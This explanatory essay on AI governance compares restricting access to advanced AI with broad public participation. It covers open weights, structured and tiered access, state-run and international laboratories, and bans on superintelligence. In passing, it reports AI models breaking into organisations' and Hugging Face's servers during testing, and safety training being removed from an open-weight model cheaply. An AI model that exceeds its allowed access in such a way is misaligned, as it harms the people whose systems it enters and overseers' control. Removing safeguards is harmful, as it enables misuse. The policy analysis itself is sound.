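# Restricting access to advanced AI versus broad participation in governing it

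## Who may use advanced AI, and who decides

Policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to determine who may use, study or build the most capable systems, and who takes part in making that rule. The two answers are largely independent. A daily ChatGPT user has access to a capable model but no vote on how OpenAI runs it, while a legislator may vote on an AI law without ever having used the systems it covers.

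Public argument tends to conflate who may use advanced AI with who decides on that access. Emad Mostaque, as head of Stability AI, justified giving away the company's image generator, Stable Diffusion, by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". The company itself decided to release it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) observes that he was defending free release as a way to spread control, and was not addressing who should make such a decision, or how.

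How capable AI systems should be allowed to become is a separate question from who may obtain a given capability, and on what terms. Toh and Jain (2026) make this distinction in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

### Weights, interfaces and recall

The dispute concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That group changes as new models appear, so lawmakers need a firmer test and have relied on the amount of computation used in training. According to Toh and Jain, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). A 2023 US executive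 order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Özcan and colleagues prefer this term to "open-source AI" because many developers who call their models open publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so users can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. A developer may attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but enforcement is weak. As an example, Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's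 terms explicitly prohibited.

The main alternative to publishing a model's weights is to keep them on the developer's servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term "structured access" for use of a model through an interface that the developer controls, monitors and can withdraw. Shevlane reasons that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can run on a suitable computer. Publishing the file gives people both, while an interface lets them use the tool without getting the information. For this to work, the developer needs controls on use, such as identity checks, rate limits, forbidden purposes, or limits trained into the model. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, so that users cannot remove those limits or build a version without them.

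When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through machines that the developer runs, so it can log requests, block an account, change the safeguards or switch the model off. Once someone has downloaded a model, they can keep it, copy it and give it to strangers, and the developer cannot recall or change those copies. The built-in safeguards offer little protection because they are part of the model's weights, which the holder can change. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model is therefore weak evidence about the versions that other people will make from it.

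Few dispute that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for this reason. Shevlane explains that irreversibility matters because a technology's effects are hard to forecast before deployment and may change later, as complementary tools appear or people become more inclined to misuse it. A developer who has published the weights can learn about these effects but can no longer withdraw the weights in response. The same permanence attracts firms that do not want a supplier to be able to cut them off.

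Interface access cannot be fully reversed either, because withdrawing a model does not retrieve what users have already made with it, and other people may build an equivalent. Seger and colleagues report that Google Research published a paper on cloning artistic styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse, and one person reproduced the technique in 11 days and released it. They also report that limited sharing failed for Meta, which gave academic researchers and others the weights of its LLaMA language model case by case. Somebody leaked the weights to the public a week later.

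### Four senses of "democratising AI"

Companies often promise to "democratise AI". Seger and colleagues find that people use the phrase in four ways.

Democratising use means making AI easy for a wide range of people to operate, as in Microsoft's plan to put it into every application. Democratising development means enabling more people to help design and build AI systems. In the BigScience project, for instance, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year developing BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The startup Hugging Face coordinated the project and the French government funded it. Democratising profits means distributing the money made from AI more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a firm that signed would have to donate a meaningful portion of its profits in any year when they exceeded a substantial fraction of world economic output, such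 as 1 per cent. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over how AI is used, developed and shared, and by whom.

Seger and colleagues give governance precedence over access to AI's use, development and profits, because governance is the process that settles how much access people should have. They argue that wider access is not good in itself and that its value depends on the interests and values of the people it will affect. For example, few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running an AI tool for discovering drugs, and somebody could easily use it to discover new toxins. A public that weighed this might designate particular bodies to run the tool and ask only that the resulting medicines reach anyone in need. Legal limits on certain medications and treaty limits on nuclear weapons are similar restrictions. A public with a real say may therefore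 choose to restrict access, and the restriction would then be an outcome of democratisation. For this reason, they suggest that people who mean only "available to everyone" say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratisation".

Shevlane had argued along similar lines, using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power. A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as she likes, but not the power over other people's use that a common rule requires. Open release can undermine such rules, because a community will struggle to set terms for a model that everybody already has. He also doubts that wide availability evens out power in society. Handcuffs, for example, can be widely available but mostly help police officers, who have the legal authority to make arrests.

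The argument establishes that restriction can be democratic, but it doesn't show that any existing restriction is. Restriction can also make it harder for the public to learn about the systems. Seger and colleagues themselves report the view that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws. If so, a public with no access to the systems, and no trusted outsiders who have it, may have to rely on the companies it hopes to govern for its facts.

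People can also take part in governance to different degrees. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a model from roughly 1,000 Americans and used them to refine a model. Yet the "constitution" that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 was written by a small internal team, with input from a few outside experts and the model. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore objects that the model's users had no part in it. Being consulted also does not give people the power to refuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and finds no structure that connects them. On its account, companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.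 Governments can regulate, but only within their borders.

The same distinction applies to OpenAI's plan for outside assessors. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that followed in November brought in staff from four organisations on narrower terms, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even employee-like access would only have let the evaluators study the company, and someone would still have to give them the power to halt a release.

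### Restriction and participation together

Access to advanced AI can be narrow or wide, and either few or many people can decide who gets it. Companies have put two of these four combinations into practice, and there are proposals for the other two.

The most common arrangement for the most dangerous capabilities is that a few deciders give access to a small group of users. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a model built to find and exploit security flaws, but only to a small group of customers it had vetted. Anthropic had done much the same in April, when it offered Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations under Project Glasswing, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The deciders can remain few even when a government shares the decision. O'Brien's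 *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI restricted another model to customers the Trump administration had approved.

Stable Diffusion's release gave many people access to the model, but few had a say in the decision. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In effect, the most permissive developer decides for everyone whether such a model becomes public.

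The closest example of wide access with many people deciding is a proposal for "public AI", meaning open-source systems that people can use freely and build on in their local context. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, advocates it in Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026). Cavello wants public accountability to cover which capabilities developers build, as well as the harms that regulators try to prevent.

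| | Few decide | Many decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow access** | GPT-6 Cyber: OpenAI chooses the vetted customers who may use it | Proposed: a democratic process reserves a high-risk system for designated bodies, a possibility that Seger and colleagues raise |
| **Wide access** | Stable Diffusion: Stability AI decided to let anyone download and modify it | Proposed: public AI, open-source systems with public accountability, as Cavello describes them to Mother Jones |

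The phrase "restriction versus participation" leaves out the top right-hand cell. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes something similar to that cell. A citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow frontier development. Many people would share the decision to restrain AI, but the limits would apply to how fast companies build it rather than who may use it.

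Restriction and participation conflict in some cases. If participation means taking part in development, then withholding the weights reduces it, as Seger and colleagues acknowledge. Publishing the weights can also undermine participation, because they cannot be recalled. A developer who publishes them while the public is still deliberating removes the option of withholding them. The need for speed can create another conflict, since officials may have to cut off access within hours. To address this, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly meet in advance to set the limits within which officials may act, and that an assembly can later review whether they acted legitimately.

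In other cases, the main dispute is over who decides. In November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. That would be about the narrowest access possible, and an Anthropic spokesperson cautioned that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a less restrictive option under consideration, which is to offer access through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. A legislature or an assembly could in principle choose either option, but the public had no part in this debate because it took place inside the two companies.

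### Four positions and three tools

Some people would restrict the most capable systems to vetted researchers, governments or armed forces. Others want the models to be widely available, often with their weights. Some focus instead on who decides, and want broad public participation in making the rules, whatever those rules allow. Still others want many governance designs to be proposed and compared before anyone chooses one.

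The proposals draw on three tools. Staged release makes a model available in steps, to more users or with fewer limits each time, with a check between steps. OpenAI used it in 2019 for GPT-2, a text generator that the company first withheld and then published in increasingly large versions, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. Licensing makes it illegal to build or release a model without official permission. In public deliberation, members of the public learn about a question, discuss it and give a considered judgement, sometimes in a citizens' assembly chosen by lot to resemble the population.

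## The case for confining advanced AI to researchers, governments or armed forces

People who would restrict the most capable AI systems disagree about who should hold them. Some would admit security researchers, others a national government and its armed forces, and others a single international laboratory. Some campaigners would admit nobody for now. Most of these proposals draw on one argument:

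1. Some AI capabilities let their user cause mass harm, for instance by disabling infrastructure or making a pathogen.
2. If everybody has these capabilities, a small share of people will misuse them.
3. Defending against such misuse takes longer than committing it.
4. A developer who has released a capability widely cannot easily take it back.
5. Access should therefore go only to people who are trustworthy and who need it.

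Premise 2 requires very little malice. If each of *n* holders of a dangerous capability independently has the same small probability *p* of misusing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 0.004 per cent for 40 holders and 63 per cent for a million. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows *p* and it surely varies from person to person. But they show why advocates of restriction care about the number of holders even when they think well of the average user.

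Some people have already tried to misuse these systems. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. In 2025 the company had reported that hackers used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic's account of its own systems supports premise 2. It fits less well with the idea that advanced AI is safe with governments, because Anthropic thought those hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

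### What the critics deny

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* disputes the scale of premise 1. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising environmentalists' predictions of technological catastrophe, and they think new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI. They object mostly to restriction as the remedy, because if AI-assisted hacking is still hacking, ordinary security work may achieve much of the same protection.

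Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denies premise 3. In a Wall Street Journal article he argued for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety", in which the law-abiding majority uses AI to hold off everyone else. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replies in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that nothing guarantees such a balance, and that the world might go through a period of "carnage" before reaching one. He also points out that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats, and concludes that the strategy is unreliable for cyberattacks too. That conclusion is a little hasty, because defenders can copy a software patch to millions of machines within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop, manufacture and administer. Premise 3 is therefore stronger for biology than for software, although it still has some force for software where a machine's owner lacks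 the staff to install the patch.

Critics mostly accept premise 4 but say that withholding a model achieves little if someone else soon releases a similar one. They are disputing an unstated premise, that restriction keeps the capability from attackers long enough to matter.

The conclusion also assumes that somebody can identify trustworthy holders and keep them trustworthy. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, rejects this assumption, so he could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will come to mediate all the information people receive.

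Some advocates of restriction fear the AI system more than its users. They expect companies or states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In their version of the argument, premise 2 is that the more projects there are, the more likely it is that one of them loses control of what it has built. Vetting users does not reduce that risk. The Korea Times reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and OpenAI disclosed that its own system had broken into the servers of Hugging Face. Confining those models to researchers would have prevented neither incident, because researchers were running them.

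### Researchers and defenders

The most limited proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its report *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) covers only cybersecurity and recommends "differential access", which means distributing advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The report criticizes developers for tending to base access decisions on how people might misuse a capability, without considering which defenders could use it safely. If developers withhold a capability from everyone, attackers may still find something similar in an open-weight model, steal an advanced model or, with state backing, build one. Defenders then face tools they have never been able to try, a situation the report calls an "offensive overhang".

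Under the scheme, a developer first rates the model's cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state), on a scale based on the UK AI Security Institute's. The model's overall level is its highest rating in any area, so a model rated 2 for one kind of task and 5 for another is level 5. The developer then considers which defenders are competent enough to use the model securely, and how much other people depend on them.

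Low-risk models can go to everybody, even as open weights. For riskier ones the report sketches three tiers:

- Large operating-system developers, security vendors and software suppliers get the full model with minimal safeguards.
- Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use it to write a program that proves a flaw is exploitable, but cannot use it to plan a detailed attack on a named target.
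- Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against work that could serve attack as well as defence.

For the most dangerous capabilities, the default is refusal, with exceptions for a few defenders. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments would have access.

The public still benefits, mostly through other people's work. A supplier that repairs its software protects customers who never use the model, which is why the report favours defenders whose work protects many others. It also describes a service in which a government, or whoever else controls a very capable system, keeps the system to itself but uses it to simulate attacks on other organisations' networks so that they could learn their weaknesses.

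In most of these schemes, the developer guards the system by checking identities and monitoring use, but is itself supervised much less. The report advises developers and leaves them to choose both the approach and which defenders get access, with some feedback from government. It acknowledges that vetting may delay legitimate defenders and that those who get access become targets for thieves. Water utilities, schools and hospitals may also fall further behind, since attackers already single them out and they often cannot afford basic protection.

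In June 2025, the report said that its most open approach probably suited much of the AI available at the time. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 was near the restrictive end of the report's range of approaches.

### A national government and its armed forces

A software supplier needs a cyber model for a fairly specific task, whereas a government would hold advanced AI for whatever national security turned out to require. Proposals for state control deal more with how to win a race than with what limits the winner should face.

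Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known of these proposals in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to start a project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028, partly because he thought private companies could not protect their models' weights from foreign spies. The leading laboratories would join more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site under a government chain of command. Civilian applications would come later. Other countries would receive peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves, as in "Atoms for Peace", the American offer of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. He relied for oversight on the constitutional checks that already restrain the American armed forces, which he thought safer than the judgement of a company's chief executive.

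In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme to race to and acquire AGI, like the Manhattan Project that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It recommended long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority in obtaining their supplies. It did not specify who could use the resulting system, what civilians would receive or who would supervise the holders. The recommendation supports building AGI quickly with public money, but most of the argument for exclusive state access would have to come from elsewhere.

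Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in "Superintelligence Strategy" that such a race would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into a permanent advantage, and that it would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened, by cyberattack or, at worst, by striking its data centres. In their view, this threat could deter a reckless bid for dominance if suitable stabilising measures were in place.

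Under the strategy, states would also keep powerful AI from terrorists and other rogue actors while using it to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. Companies could still sell AI to the public, so this confinement is much looser than Aschenbrenner's. The strategy's approach to oversight is peculiar, because the main check on a state that holds advanced AI is the threat of sabotage by another state. A rival might well stop a dangerous project, but it would act for its own security and would have no reason to object if that state used AI against its own citizens.

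Wang now runs AI at Meta, and his emphasis has changed. The paper's main subject was how states should behave while someone builds superintelligence, but his more recent advice is about what the industry should build. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he warned late in 2026 that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, and he urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. He wrote that a good future probably requires "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions".

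*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a post from March 2025, gives arguments for and against state control without taking a side. Having fewer independent projects would reduce the chances of a reckless deployment or a malicious order, and governments are typically more patient than companies. But state control would also concentrate power in few hands and replace a contest between firms with one between states that have a history of distrust and war. The post adds that a government could take control without nationalising anything. Officials could visit the laboratories, ask to follow their progress and mention the laws on exporting military technology. Such control would be quick to arrange, but the public and the legislature might not know it existed.

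### One international laboratory

If the danger comes from a race between states, giving advanced AI to one of them does not remove it. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, proposed in the Financial Times in April 2023 that researchers who wanted to build what he called "God-like AI" should have to do so on an "island", a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and products could leave the island only once they had been proved safe. He wanted an intergovernmental body to run it, as with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, so that profit would not drive the research.

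In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an institution that would be the only one allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Member states would order cloud providers to refuse larger training runs and would use export controls to keep AI chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue.

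MAGIC would screen candidates for security risks and conflicts of interest, select researchers for their expertise, and try to represent many countries. The researchers would work in separate compartments under strict monitoring, and anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison. Their first task would be to build systems that were provably safe and about as capable as existing ones. If they failed, work would stop until somebody found a better method.

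Every member state would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments. MAGIC would check these for danger before releasing them. Members might later share profits from general-purpose systems too. A country could therefore gain from joining even if none of its citizens worked at MAGIC.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that openness to all nations conflicts with security, so they settle for having many countries join the ban but few take part in the research. They also accept that a single secret laboratory may make slower progress on safety than many competing groups would. The laboratory might have to keep even its safety findings secret. If MAGIC learned to get the same performance from a smaller model, for example, an outsider could apply the method to a large model and build a far more powerful one. They don't address whether states would agree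 to the plan, which is a large omission because the ban depends on that agreement.

*Taking control* (2023), which takes up the plan, promises "democratic oversight" of the most dangerous AI, but it would let "world leaders and AI experts" decide when an innovation would be safe and beneficial. Citizens would have a say only through their governments, and those in undemocratic member states would have hardly any say at all.

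### Nobody, until conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

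The statement avoids having to choose a trustworthy holder by excluding everyone. It restricts development but lets people keep using existing AI. Lifting the ban would also require public consent, so experts and governments could not do it by themselves. The statement is a single sentence and doesn't explain who would enforce the ban or how public consent would be established. An opinion poll, a referendum and a legislative vote could give different results, and people in different countries may disagree.

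In September 2026, the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute, told CBS News that the probability of an unrestrained race ending in loss of control within a few decades was "way above 50%". This is one campaigner's estimate. Common Dreams reports that after Wang's warning, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, sets out a fuller plan in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his long essay *Keep The Future Human*. He would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. He would allow AI with only one or two of these properties, which he calls "Tool AI", under rules that grow stricter as the risk rises. Examples include a bot that bids in auctions, which acts by itself but can do nothing else, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human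 players of Go but excels only in that narrow domain. Doctors and scientists could have powerful tools of this kind, and he thinks such tools would provide almost everything people want from AI.

He concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer to arrive. He accepts the delay because almost everyone will still get the benefits if humanity waits until superintelligence is safe, whereas a mistake made in haste could kill everyone. This argument is persuasive if the wait is fairly short and other countries wait too. The longer the wait lasts, the more people die of diseases that better AI might have cured, and the more tempting it becomes for somebody to stop waiting.

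Aguirre wants strong restrictions on the public release of Tool AI, like those on the details of nuclear and explosive technology, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model. To guard the boundary, governments would control large-scale computing through security hardware built into chips. He also wants the US government to replace any "Manhattan project" for AGI with an "Apollo project" for controllable AI, including mathematical proofs that features such as an off-switch work.

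Keep The Future Human is more specific than the other plans about how the public would share in AI. Governments under democratic oversight, or nonprofit organisations, would develop some of it. Companies might have to pay the people whose data they train on, and a public fund could hold shares in AI firms and pay dividends. Everyone would have an AI assistant with a duty to put its user's interests ahead of its supplier's. Most of these institutions do not exist yet, and Aguirre expects resistance from those who already hold power.

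### How far nuclear weapons are a guide

Nearly all of these plans borrow something from nuclear history, whether the Manhattan Project, deterrence or controls on dangerous materials. The comparison works best for building frontier models. Few organisations can build them, because it takes many specialised chips and a great deal of money. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and customs officers can stop them, somewhat as inspectors track uranium.

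But the computation needed for a given result falls as programmers find better methods. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose lowering the threshold over time. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under a rule written for a few very large projects, and eventually the necessary computing power might be too widely available to police.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model exists. A stolen bomb is a single weapon, but someone who steals a model's weights can make more copies at almost no cost, and the owner still has a working model. Hausenloy and colleagues are encouraged by the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The project hid its work from the public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a near copy in 1949. Soviet engineers still needed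 years to produce the plutonium and build the weapon, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would need only computers to run them on.

Civilian use of AI is also harder to separate from harmful use. Inspectors can let a country run a power station while watching for bomb-making, because most reactors use uranium far less enriched than a weapon requires. Cyber skills have no such dividing line. *Asymmetry by Design* pairs each offensive skill it lists with a defensive one and notes how much they overlap. A program that tests a network for weaknesses can help its owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. Banning a general-purpose model also takes away its use for teaching, translation and programming, and a bomb has no comparable uses to lose.

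Deterrence also carries over poorly to AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals may be unable to see what they are supposed to deter. A missile silo shows up on a satellite photograph, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a superintelligence or serving chatbots. A state that misjudged a rival's progress could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The number of players matters too. Open Forum points out that strategists struggled to keep the Cold War stable with two main powers, and that wide access to superhuman AI could mean 8.3 billion players.

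*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* offers more useful precedents. The US government greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, had moderate success with missiles and failed with cryptography. A trained model is much like cryptography, which is software that anyone can copy and every bank needs. Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it requires scarce chips and huge buildings. On this reading, states have a reasonable chance of controlling who makes such models but a poor chance of controlling a model that has leaked, so much depends on how well the holders guard it.

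Hausenloy and colleagues also cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Agreement was much easier because manufacturers had a workable substitute. The safer kinds of AI that MAGIC would develop are not yet such a substitute. Hausenloy and colleagues expect them to carry a "safety tax", meaning that they would be less capable or slower to develop, and would lose to riskier systems in open competition.

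### Trusted to do what?

People trust someone to do a particular thing, but the conclusion of the restriction argument treats trustworthiness as a general quality of a person or institution. A hospital may trust a security firm to test its network and still not want that firm to read its patients' records. Researchers usually want to understand a system and publish what they find, while officials have laws to enforce and ministers to satisfy, and soldiers prepare to defeat an enemy. An armed force may have the model specifically to attack another country's networks, so a low rate of criminal misuse is little evidence of how often it would use the model to do harm.

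A dispute in early 2026 showed how far these aims can diverge. Anthropic would not agree to a contract unless the Department of Defense promised not to use the company's AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, objected that the company wanted "to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Both would be on most lists of trusted holders, yet neither trusted the other to decide how to use the model. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that handing control to the government would be dangerous. The episode counts equally against leaving the decision to a company, because voters cannot remove it.

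Differential access partly meets this objection, because it matches each capability to a defender's role and lets the developer monitor how the defender uses it. The plans for a state-run project meet it much less well, because they give access to an institution with many purposes and then rely on its general good character or on the law.

In Open Forum, Wroe replies that nobody wants governments to have limitless access while individuals and companies go without, and that the real alternative to open release is regulation by accountable, elected governments. This describes most regulators fairly, but it overlooks Aschenbrenner's project, which would put the decisive systems under government command and leave civilian uses for later, and the extreme version of differential access, in which only developers and governments would have access. Voters, courts and legislators can hold elected governments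 to account only if they find out what those governments are doing, and the secrecy that protects the weights makes that harder. Under MAGIC's rules, a scientist who saw the consortium misusing its system would risk prison for telling anyone outside.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now leads the AI Futures Project. In a September 2026 post quoted by CBS News, he wrote that even if the companies learned to control superintelligence, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". Better control would then make the choice of who holds the system more dangerous, because the system would reliably do whatever the few people in charge of it wanted.

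## The case for wide access to the models themselves

Many people want companies to publish their models because they, like Kokotajlo, fear concentrated power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the fullest early version of their argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He was responding to "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models.

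Howard considers two futures. If AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten society, such rules are merely unnecessary and shelter a few established companies. He is more interested in the future for which the white paper's authors wrote their rules, where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. He thinks the rules would do the most damage there:

1. A frontier model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will do no harm with it.
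2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and offer them only a narrow service, such as a chat window.
3. People with the full model can do far more than customers of the service can, and their lead grows because they can use the model to build a better one.
4. Anyone who wants money or power will then try to get a full model, by training one, stealing one, or getting a job at a company that has one or at the agency that licenses them.
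5. Power ends up with the very rich and the unscrupulous, and everybody else lacks the means to resist them.

The advantage in step 3 comes from holding the weights, which lets people fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) and study its internal workings. On step 4, Howard estimated that training a model like GPT-4 cost about $100 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. Thieves could also use bribery or blackmail to get the weights.

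Howard says that restriction cannot stop models from spreading and also that it confines them to a few. These claims seem to conflict unless stolen copies go mostly to criminals and rich organisations while law-abiding people obey the rules. But he also imagines hackers distributing copies on hidden websites. If enough people got them, the gap in step 3 would narrow, at least for that model.

Step 2 is weaker because it follows only if the regulator demands a guarantee, which regulators rarely do. Governments license drivers without a guarantee that they will never run somebody over. A rule that aimed to lower the risk could allow arrangements between a chat window and a public download, such as the tiers for security firms in *Asymmetry by Design*. Howard's argument therefore works better against a promise of complete safety than against restriction in general.

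### Regulating use and requiring disclosure

Howard would regulate what people do with models. Under ordinary liability, a person who causes harm with a tool is responsible for it, and the toolmaker usually isn't unless it was negligent or clearly contributed. He would add stricter rules for risky applications, such as medicine. Anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection and, in some cases, get a safety audit first. Developers might also have to publish how they built their datasets and models, much as food companies print nutrition labels.

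Liability deters people who have something to lose and whom the police can find. It does little to deter a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service, so for the worst harms Howard relies on protecting the places where an attack would happen. His example is a benchtop DNA printer that could make a dangerous pathogen. He concedes that securing every such machine would be a big job, but says it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

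Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model only calculates numbers until somebody connects it to something. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 complicate this argument, since they happened while the companies were testing their systems. Howard could reply that testing a model with tools and a network connection already counts as using it. That would preserve his distinction between development and use, but a law on use would then have to govern what companies do in their laboratories before they have a product, which is close to the regulation of development he opposes.

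### Howard's premises in 2026

Howard wrote that "we have time," citing an estimate by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK. They put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. Their forecast could still prove right, because their demanding definition includes cheap robots able to do physical work. But it no longer supports waiting, because companies were already restricting models in 2026 for their hacking skills, which don't require robots. Even Mark Zuckerberg, the best-known defender of wide access, predicts in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, that people will be using superintelligence within a few years.

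Howard's central argument does not depend on slow progress, because it starts from the assumption that AI becomes enormously powerful. Faster progress makes the gap between those with the full model and everyone else more urgent, but it weakens his advice to hold off legislating until society has learned more.

His second premise was that volunteers could train large models by pooling their home computers. Gamers' machines contain the same kind of chip that AI developers use, and in 2023, he said, the world had more computing capacity for games than for AI. Volunteers had already pooled computers for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. A government that wanted to limit training would therefore have to monitor personal computers, which he thought unacceptable.

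In 2026 the leading open-weight models come from companies. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash, all Chinese. Training a model on pooled home computers is also physically difficult, because the machines must keep exchanging updates and home internet connections carry far less data than data-centre cables. Wide access to strong models therefore depends on a few firms willing to publish them. A government can easily find the firms on its own territory, but Washington does not have the same power over Moonshot or DeepSeek. Howard's doubts about enforcement therefore still hold, though not for the reason he gave.

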